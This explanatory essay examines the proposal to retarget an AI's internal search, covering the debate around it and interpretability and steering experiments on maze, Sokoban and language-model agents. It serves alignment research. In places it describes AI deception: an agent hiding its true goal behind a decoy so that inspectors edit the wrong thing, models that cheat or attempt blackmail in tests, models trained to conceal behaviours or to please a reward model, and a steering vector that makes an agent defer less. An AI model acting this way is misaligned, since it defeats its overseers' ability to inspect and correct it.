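When engineers change $(x_G,y_G)$, the heuristic changes too. However, a network trained with only one goal could store the 25 distances to (5,5) instead of computing them with a formula, and engineers would then have to find and replace those distances as well. Both versions behave identically until the goal moves, so training does not directly favor the formula, although it may be more compact.

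Research on learned heuristics gives some support to both sides. *Towards Learning Foundation Models for Heuristic Functions to Solve Pathfinding Problems* (2024) describes DeepCubeA, a program that learns a separate heuristic for each kind of puzzle, such as Rubik's Cube or Sokoban. Some heuristics work across many domains without retraining, but they do not perform as well as learned ones. This suggests that specializing to an environment improves performance, as Wentworth expects, and that general methods such as relaxation may be weak substitutes for learning. Futuhi and Sturtevant study learned heuristics that depend on the goal, and derive the first guarantees that such heuristics generalize beyond their training examples. Learned heuristics can therefore be retargetable, at least when researchers design the training for different goals.

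### Shah on proposals and the "outermost call"

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, doubted in the comments on Wentworth's first post that the AI systems that matter will contain a retargetable search. He considers this a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. Search also takes more computation than heuristics. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations cannot compare $10^{100}$ plans. It could compare ten or perhaps a million, but its success would then depend mostly on generating good plans to compare, and a new goal might not change which plans it generates.

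*Searching for Search* suggests measuring this in bits of optimization, where each halving of the number of candidates counts as one bit. Finding one plan among $10^{100}$ takes about 332 bits. Choosing the best of a million candidates supplies only about 20, so the process that generates the million has to supply the other 312. If training tuned that process to the old goal, the new goal has little influence on the final choice. AlphaZero's search would have the same problem if its old policy network rarely proposed the moves that a new evaluator favored.

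Wentworth replied that Shah was describing brute-force search, which lists complete plans and tests each one. A person planning a trip to the grocery store might instead look for a free slot in their calendar, then choose a store near where they will be at that time. Each decision rules out many plans that the person never has to consider. A* also builds routes piece by piece instead of comparing complete ones.

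Shah answered that A* would make retargeting harder, because engineers would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal. A* heuristics are already specific to the setting and the goal, and a more powerful AI would presumably need even more specialized ones. In response, Wentworth proposed relaxation, along with a stock of heuristics that suit the environment whatever the goal.

They then discussed what the AI as a whole might look like. If it were a single A* search that only ever pursued one goal, Shah saw no reason why training would not fill it with heuristics for that goal. Alternatively, the AI might use search as a subroutine, with another part formulating the problems for it to solve, which was roughly the design Wentworth had in mind. Shah argued that the important question would then be how that other part determines which problems to formulate. Replacing it with a fixed goal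 might cripple the AI. If it would not, Shah asked why training had not already replaced that part with a fixed goal of earning reward.

Wentworth answered that the search has to accept new goals because it calls itself to solve subproblems, and that engineers should retarget only the "outermost call". Suppose the mouse wants to reach the corner but has to get through a locked door. The outermost call searches for a plan to reach the corner, and it makes further calls to plan how to fetch the key and open the door. If engineers replaced the goal in every call with "reach the cheese", the mouse could no longer plan to fetch the key. If they replace only the outermost goal, the mouse can still fetch the key whenever the cheese is behind the door.

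Shah accepted that a trained AI could have this design and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail, though further problems might appear once someone specified the design in detail. But Shah expected real systems to rely more on learned responses to familiar tasks, with search playing a minor role.

An AI could also have a general search without an outermost call. Learned responses might set the search's goal according to the situation, so that seeing a key triggers a search for a route to it, and seeing a chest triggers a search for a route to the chest. No single goal would lie behind these searches, so engineers would have to change the triggers one by one. Language models may have a similar problem. A user can easily give them a new task in a prompt, but this doesn't change their tendencies to follow, misread or game instructions.

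Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with complete access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would be possible, because people take on new jobs and goals all the time. But he also said that most people act mostly on stored habits and use search much less, so someone whose search had a single fixed target would behave quite differently from a normal human. Shah could therefore still be right, since habits formed under the old goal could continue to govern much of what the person does.

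### The Stockfish objection

Mark Xu, another commenter, argued that retargeting would make an AI much less competent. The chess program Stockfish combines a retargetable search with heuristics that are useful only for winning. If engineers gave it the goal of maximizing the number of pawns it ever has, estimates of who is winning would no longer help it choose which moves to examine. Its tables of solved endgames would also be useless. (Taken literally, this goal is trivial, because each player starts with eight pawns and can never gain more. A better example would be keeping as many pawns as possible until move 40.) Finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably require a separate learning process.

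Stockfish has since come to depend even more on learning. Version 16.1 removed the last hand-written evaluation rules and relies entirely on neural networks to evaluate positions. A related program, Fairy-Stockfish, applies Stockfish's methods to other goals. According to *Chess Variant Engines*, a directory of such programs, it is the strongest open-source engine in many chess variants, including antichess, in which players try to lose all their pieces. Developers can configure it for new variants and train neural networks for it. So the search can be reused for the opposite goal, but Xu is right that the heuristics may need new training.

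Xu likened a general algorithm to random sorting and a specialized one to quicksort. Sorting ten different numbers by random shuffling takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons. But quicksort is also retargetable, because it can sort by size, by price or alphabetically if someone changes the rule for comparing two items. Its speed comes from structure that all sorting problems share, not from a particular order. An AI could similarly get most of its efficiency from knowledge of its environment and lose little efficiency when its goal changes. Stockfish's evaluation is less favorable to retargeting, because it estimates progress towards one particular result.

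One respondent agreed with Xu that training rewards specialization but argued that highly specialized systems would not be general AI, and that general AI poses most of the extreme risk. Xu answered that an AI can be general and still much better at some goals than others. Humans are much better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron, although they can do both. An AI that wanted to promote human values would also have the same problem as its developers, because it could easily train powerful tools to increase things it can measure, but not to promote values it can't.

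How much this matters depends on competition. Another commenter thought engineers could retarget all the relevant AIs, which would then promote human values inefficiently but well enough. Xu expected the AIs to lose too much ability for that, and compared the loss to using support vector machines, an old machine-learning method, when everyone else has deep learning. If Xu is right, companies would be tempted not to retarget their AIs, or to keep training them afterwards. Further training would restore their abilities but could introduce a new proxy goal.

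A search might be worth finding even if retargeting it wouldn't help. One reader suggested that developers could treat a wrong goal as a warning, change the training, and start again until they found the goal they wanted.

### Finding the target and detecting concealed goals

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) keeps retargeting the search as the last step of Wentworth's plan for alignment. The main obstacle it identifies is our poor understanding of natural abstractions, which are concepts any capable mind should find useful. For example, the molecules of a gas collide so often that small uncertainties about their motion grow rapidly, and soon an observer can predict little more than what follows from the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules. Any mind that studies gases should therefore develop these concepts, whatever its internal design.

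Human values may not be natural in this way. One commenter on the update argued that concepts such as love and humor depend on how human minds work, and may be much less natural for an AI. How people would extend their values to new situations may also depend on the human mind, so an AI that has people's current concepts of those values might extend them differently.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that an AI learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires. Suppose the mouse's concept of cheese is "something yellow that smells", because nothing else in its mazes fits that description. If engineers retarget its search to this concept, the mouse will go to the cheese in every familiar maze, but in a new maze it may go to a yellow sponge that someone used to clean up milk. Retargeting would then have replaced one proxy goal with another. The post suggests including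 the search's target in the training signal throughout training, so that the AI has a reason to refine the concept as it learns more. Developers would again have to specify the target well, because training on a poor proxy is risky.

These problems remain even if programmers write the search themselves, as in AlphaZero. A commenter who works on brain-like AI pointed out that engineers could then look for concepts in the AI's world model and directly set how much it values each one. The engineers would know where the search is, but they would still have to choose the right concepts, decide how those concepts apply in unusual cases, and keep the AI safe until it had learned them.

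Some readers also worried that an AI with a wrong goal might hide it. If the AI understood how engineers inspected it, it could represent its real goal in a form their tools miss and let them edit a decoy. The mouse would then go to the cheese in every test, because cooperating until the tests ended would serve its hidden goal of reaching the corner. Engineers might prevent this by inspecting the network continuously from the start of training, so that they find its goals before it can hide them. This would be expensive, and it would work only if the tools can recognize a goal while the search is still forming. *Searching for Search* notes that nobody knows what form a goal takes in a learned search. The goal is an evaluation function in AlphaZero and a set of coordinates in A*, but a network could represent it in a very different way.

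Shah raised a related objection, that retargeting is useless without very good interpretability tools, while other methods can benefit from weaker ones. For example, in debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a human judges between them. One AI could point out neurons showing that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody understands the rest of the opponent's network. Retargeting can't use partial information in this way, although the suggested use of a detected goal as a warning would work with somewhat weaker tools.

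### Would an AI without a retargetable search be safe?

As a fallback in case the assumptions fail, Wentworth raises the possibility that dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search, in which case an AI without one might not be very dangerous. One reason to take this seriously is that an AI that can't plan for unfamiliar goals may also be unable to find new ways to gain power or evade control.

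But an AI can have an internal search that isn't retargetable. The search might have a single goal so entangled with its heuristics that engineers can't separate them. Xu's argument implies that training could favor this design because it is more efficient. Such an AI could be a very capable planner whose goal would be especially hard to correct. The Sokoban network is a harmless example of a planner in which nobody has found a separate goal to replace. The fallback gives no reassurance about dangerous planners of this kind.

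An AI that does no search might still pursue a wrong goal competently. The CoinRun agents skilfully ran past the coin, and nobody has shown that they search. Their mistakes did no harm because they could only move a character through a video game, but similar agents in control of money or machinery could do damage. Vendrov notes in a footnote that very capable control processes, which constantly correct their course without comparing plans, could be as lethal as search. Vendrov still guesses that, at a given level of ability, search is more likely to fail catastrophically.

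*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) argues that current language models are very capable but have no apparent agent structure, and that they choose from an enormous collection of short procedures, often trying one strategy after another. When they cheat or attempt blackmail in tests, their actions look opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan. If this is right, there would be no central search to retarget, and developers would have to find and weaken the harmful procedures one at a time. The post describes much of its reasoning as speculative, and commenters replied that short procedures can add up to long plans when a model reasons in writing. By the post's own account, models that may lack a central search still cheat, so the absence of one can at most rule out the most extreme dangers.

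Wentworth adds that if the assumptions fail, many other alignment methods will fail too. This is most plausible for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because interpretability tools are of little use if nobody can understand the AI's concepts. It is less plausible for the assumption about search, since debate, for example, does not depend on how an AI produces its answers.

### Five conditions for success

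For retargeting to correct a wrong goal and preserve the AI's abilities, all of the following have to hold.

| Condition | If it fails | What the mouse might do |
|---|---|---|
| A search exists | Engineers have no search to edit and must change the learned responses | Runs to the corner as before |
| One search governs behavior | Other searches or learned responses still pursue the old goal | Goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others |
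| The search's goal is separable | Changing the goal also damages the planning | Gets stuck or wanders |
| The AI has an accurate concept of the target | The search pursues the closest concept available, which may be another proxy goal | Goes to the cheese until a new maze contains something similar |
| The heuristics transfer to the new goal | The search is slow or examines mostly plans that suit the old goal | Takes too long, or runs to the corner when time is short |

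Some of the conditions are related. A search that calls itself has to accept different goals, so if training produces such a search, its goal is more likely to be separable and some of its heuristics are likely to transfer. This does not ensure that the target concept is accurate, because a network could plan perfectly for any goal it receives and still have only a crude representation of what its users want.

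Engineers should quickly notice some of these failures, such as a mouse that gets stuck after the edit or still runs to the corner in every maze. An inaccurate target concept is harder to detect because the mouse passes every test in familiar mazes. A second search, or a learned response that takes over only in rare situations, could go unnoticed in the same way. One reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that an AI may also use search to work out what is true. For example, the mouse might compare possible locations of the cheese to find the one that best explains a smell. If engineers retargeted that search by mistake, the mouse would believe whatever suited its new goal and set off for cheese that wasn't there.

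## Experiments that redirect a network from the inside

An edit to a network's activations or weights can force a different next action, strengthen or weaken an existing tendency, or install a new goal that the agent pursues competently around obstacles. Only the last is retargeting. If an edit makes the mouse turn left at a junction, but the mouse turns back at the next square and runs to the corner, the edit has forced a single move. If the mouse stops making detours for cheese but otherwise runs the same routes, the edit has weakened a tendency. To show retargeting, engineers would have to choose a new destination and check that the mouse reaches it from many starting points, even when walls force it to move away first.

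These effects are easy to confuse because each changes what the agent does. For instance, Taufeeque and colleagues could reliably change the Sokoban agent's next action without giving it a new goal. Researchers have come closer to retargeting one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents.

### A maze network with channels for the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. During 200 million steps of training, the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top right 5-by-5 region of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top right corner.

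To find out what determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner, the researchers recorded 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes to the two split at a junction. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the junction to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese. If the agent were planning the shortest route, its choice would depend on the number of steps and not on the straight-line distance from the junction. But it went to the cheese more often when the cheese was close to the junction in a straight line, even after controlling for the number of steps. That looks more like a response to nearby cheese than a comparison of routes, although the distances are correlated and the researchers are more confident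 about the effect of steps.

About halfway through the network, 128 channels each hold a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 channels in which high values marked the position of the cheese. They then ran the agent in one maze while replacing these channels' values with values from another maze. The most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

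### Moving the destination with one activation

The researchers next changed a single activation in channel 55, one of these channels, setting it to a large positive value at the position corresponding to a chosen square. In some mazes, the agent went to that square instead of the real cheese. In others, it did not go to the chosen square, just as it sometimes does not go to real cheese.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted every open square in turn, and calculated how likely the agent was to take the direct route. If the route has $t$ moves and the policy gives the correct move $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ the probability $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$, the score is

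$$\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

This score is an average probability per move, so long and short routes can be compared. In 13-by-13 mazes, the mean score over all squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These scores are not success rates. On a ten-move route with a score of 0.647, the probability that the agent makes all ten correct moves in a row is $0.647^{10} \approx 0.013$. With a score of 0.695, it is about 0.026. The agent can still arrive after a wrong turn, so its chance of reaching the square is higher than these probabilities.

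Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

Success also depended on where the target was. The agent starts in the bottom left, and the edits worked less well the farther the target was from its usual route to the top right corner. They also worked less well in larger mazes. Even so, at every distance the edited agent was more likely to reach the target than the unedited one. When the researchers copied in channel values from mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner, the agent usually went to the top right anyway.

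This edit, like an edit to the Sokoban network's target channel, only gave the agent false information about where its goal was. To make the agent look for exits instead of cheese, an engineer would still have to find the exits and mark them in the channel.

### Edits that would have repaired the agent

Mini and colleagues also tried to change how strongly the agent pursued each of its two destinations. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the activations, which they called the cheese vector. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. The effect was often the same as hiding the cheese from the agent. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

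The researchers made a top-right vector in a similar way, by comparing a maze that had an open path to the extreme corner with the original maze, which had none. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the agent showed both effects.

The reverse edits did not work. Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner. Correcting the goal misgeneralization would have required one of these two edits, so the vectors could not restore the intended goal, although they could make the wrong one more dominant.

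### Does redirecting an agent require search?

Nobody has shown that the maze network searches. The edits could also have worked on a policy that moves in a general direction without searching for a path, if the cheese channels set that direction. Such a policy would often get stuck on the way to squares far from its usual route, but a search with heuristics for the old goal would also do worse on those squares. We therefore can't tell which of the two the network uses from where the edits succeeded.

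Other agents show more clearly that redirection does not require search. A goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, takes a description of the goal $g$ as an input alongside the state $s$ and outputs an action $a$. During training, the goal changes from episode to episode, and the agent earns a reward for reaching that episode's goal. Users can then redirect the agent by changing $g$, but training only fits its responses to the goals that appeared in those episodes.

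In the robot experiments in *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (2025), a policy that received an image of the object to grasp succeeded in 62% of attempts on objects from its training but only 28% on new ones. A policy that instead received a mask, which marks the object's position in the camera view, succeeded in 89% of attempts on familiar objects and about 90% on new ones. The mask presents a new object in a familiar form, as a region to reach for. It would not help with goals that a region can't express, such as placing the object gently on a shelf.

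A goal can also be farther away than the range seen in training. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simulated four-legged robots trained on goals at most 10 meters away and then had to reach goals up to 50 meters away. Some methods generalized better than others, but none perfectly.

A planner can have the same problem. *Dueling World Models* (2026) tested a planner that had to reach a goal square in a grid of four rooms. Training episodes ended when the agent reached the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded transitions started from that square. The network represented the goal as if it were 10.5 squares from its true position, and the planner never succeeded, although its predictions about other squares were almost perfect. When the agent was allowed to walk through the goal during data collection, success rose to 100%. Retargeting a search can therefore fail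 because its model represents the new goal badly.

### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers can see where an agent goes in a maze, but with a language model they may first have to find out what its goal is. Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors can do this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts how teams played a blind auditing game with a model deliberately trained to give whatever answers a reward model is likely to favor, an objective called reward-model sycophancy. Teams identified the objective, and one of their tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into features that people can often interpret.

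This result is encouraging for the first step of Wentworth's proposal, which needs tools that can recognize concepts inside a network. But a team can work out a network's objective without finding the part that produces it. Marks and colleagues also used methods that need no access to the activations, such as having the model write the user's next message, which may contain information it withholds in its replies as the assistant.

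Later tests suggest that looking inside a model adds less than this success might imply. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which had another model write many texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% using only the target's outputs. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, especially those trained on written descriptions of their behavior, but made little difference on average with models trained on example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on either type. The investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence,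 so a more capable one might do better with the same tools.

Deliberately trained behaviors may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched how often each quirk appeared. How easily interpretability tools could detect the quirk still depended strongly on the training method. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed the quirk examples into normal training instead of adding a separate stage. They were generally much harder to detect in models that learned by imitating another model's outputs. Neither study tried to replace the hidden behavior with a chosen goal.

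### Steering traits and what it costs

Most attempts to change a language model's behavior from the inside use activation steering. One common version compares examples that show a trait with examples that show its opposite, and averages the differences between their activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}), \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two examples in pair $i$, $x$ is the activation to edit, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the change. The cheese vector works the same way with a single pair.

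Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied this method to seven traits in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of the traits, corrigibility and a survival instinct, bear directly on whether people can correct an AI. For each trait and direction, Raj chose the strength that changed the trait most while keeping the estimated loss of accuracy on three standard benchmarks within a fixed limit, then tested it on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the trait and stayed within the limit. The share rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with 5. Even successful settings could harm abilities that the three benchmarks don't measure, and the changes did not always carry over from multiple-choice answers to free writing. Choosing the corrigible answer more often also does not show that a model has acquired corrigibility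 as a goal.

Prompting a model may work better than steering its activations. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. No activation-steering method had a stronger effect than the best prompting method without causing more side effects. However, prompting is less useful if a model has a hidden goal that leads it to disregard the prompt.

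Steering a model toward one behavior can also change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering affected 67 behaviors in three models. Strengthening one behavior sometimes strengthened a second, even though strengthening the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of these side effects, so engineers cannot rule out interference just because the vectors point in different directions.

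A steering vector can mainly change a trait other than the one it is named for. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five vectors for traits such as persistence and tool use in an agent with 35 billion parameters. All five mainly made the agent act more independently and defer less to the user. The persistence vector raised the measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but the measure of persistence by only 0.52, so an engineer who used it to make the agent more persistent would mostly have got one that asked for permission less often.

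Steering can also shape a model's weights. In preventative steering, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that training is less likely to build the trait into the weights, and remove the vector afterwards. Proponents recommend the method because it preserves general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that it still changed which requests models refused, and that the size of the change depended on the trait.

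### Redirecting a language model's next task

Steering vectors usually represent a trait, but a retargetable agent needs a representation of what to do next. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for one in the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They gave the model prompts listing two to four tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and had it write code for each in turn. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next task before the model starts writing code for it.

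In the main experiment, two prompts had the same first two tasks but different third tasks. After the model finished the shared tasks, the researchers let a broader set of 250 heads read the task description from the other prompt. The model then carried out the other prompt's third task about 94% of the time, even when that prompt specified a different programming language. It wrote suitable code in the language of its original prompt, so the edit transferred the task without determining the exact code.

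This result meets part of the standard for retargeting, because the model applied its existing skills to a different task. But the new task was familiar in kind, and the edit had to stay in place while the model wrote. Sen Sharma and colleagues also report that models of this size do not reliably keep pursuing a sub-goal when they meet planted obstacles.

They propose that the model keeps to a task by repeatedly rereading its instructions. The representation becomes readable only after layer 40 of 64, and passing it to a later token takes at least one layer, so the model could carry it forward for at most 24 tokens. Yet it often stayed active for more than 30. So for a task given in the prompt, there may be no stored goal to replace, only text that the model keeps rereading. A goal learned in training would not appear in the prompt, and this experiment does not show where the model would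 store it.

Redundancy is another obstacle. The model could still do most of its tasks when the researchers blocked the 122 heads from reading the instructions, and its performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250. An edit that misses some of the relevant heads may therefore have little effect.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that information was even less localized in GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated a small grid. They copied in activations from a version of the grid with the goal or the agent in a different place. In 456 attempts across the three layers they tested, copying a single layer never changed the model's next move. Copying all layers at once always did, but this replaces so much that it is almost like showing the model the other grid. In the maze network, changing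 one activation out of 32,768 had been enough to change the agent's destination.

### Do the changes last through long tasks?

An edit that works on one answer may fail when a model has to take many actions in a row. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured how much steering the same model needed in a single chat reply and in a task with several rounds of tool use. Llama-3.1-8B needed a strength of 4.8 in chat and 5.9 as an agent to reach half the full effect, while Qwen2.5-7B needed 33.0 in chat but only 20.6 as an agent. Developers who set the strength in chat would therefore steer the Llama agent too weakly and the Qwen agent too strongly. Too much strength can also destroy the effect. In OLMo-2-7B, the steered behavior appeared in nearly all agent runs at a strength of 30 but in almost none at 43, where the model's output was incoherent.

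Some edits do work late in a long task. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes a vector that represents the decision to use a tool. Researchers derived it from programming tasks and applied it in customer-service conversations of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens. Removing it suppressed 36.7% of the tool calls the model would have made, and adding it produced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors of the same size changed at most 1.5% of these decisions. However, the researchers changed only one decision in each test and did not follow the agent to the end of the task.

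Researchers have also steered an agent throughout a task. In a simulated household example from *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), steering shortened one task from 33 steps to 14 by making the agent plan earlier and place objects sooner, but the task itself stayed the same. None of these studies gave an agent a new goal and showed that it kept pursuing that goal through a long series of obstacles.

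### A direct test of the proposal

A direct test of Wentworth's proposal needs a network with a known internal search and a goal it was never trained on. The Sokoban network is a good candidate because researchers already know how it builds its routes. The new goal could be to push every box into a corner. Training on the normal game discourages such pushes because they usually make the level unsolvable. Boxes still end up in corners during training, by mistake or because a target is there, so the network should be able to represent the new goal state. This avoids the problem with the planner that had never observed its goal square from the inside.

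Engineers would change the weights so that the network starts its backward routes from corners instead of targets. They could adjust the edit on one set of levels, but would then have to freeze it and test it on new ones. The old targets should stay visible in the levels, to show whether the agent still pushes boxes towards them. Some levels should also require the agent to push a box away from its corner first, so that simply pushing towards the nearest corner would fail.

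The edited network's success rate means little by itself, so the test needs three comparisons.

| Network | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Same design, trained from the start to push boxes into corners | How well a specialist can do |
| Original network, shown pictures with targets painted on the corners and the old ones removed | How well the existing search works when the goal arrives in a familiar form |
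| Original network with random edits of the same size | How often boxes reach corners by chance |

If the success rates of the edited network, the specialist and the randomly edited network are $S_E$, $S_T$ and $S_R$, the share of competence that survives retargeting is

$$\frac{S_E - S_R}{S_T - S_R}$$

With rates of 60%, 90% and 10%, for example, the share would be 0.625. If the network with painted targets solved 85% of the levels, most of the loss would come from how the engineers connected the new goal. If it solved only 60%, the loss would more likely come from the search and its heuristics.

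The engineers would also have to confirm that the search caused any success. If it did, routes to the corners should appear in the path channels before the agent moves, and erasing those routes should sharply reduce the agent's success, as it did in the original game. Repeating the edit on a feedforward Sokoban network, which may not search, would help show whether search makes retargeting easier.

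If the agent still pushed boxes onto the old targets after the edit, some part of the network would still be using the old goal. If it planned routes to the corners but did not make the last push, the search would be using the new goal while a habit from the old game blocked the final move. Engineers could then train the edited network briefly on the new goal and count the steps it needs to match the specialist. If it needed nearly as many as an unedited copy, retargeting would have saved little training.
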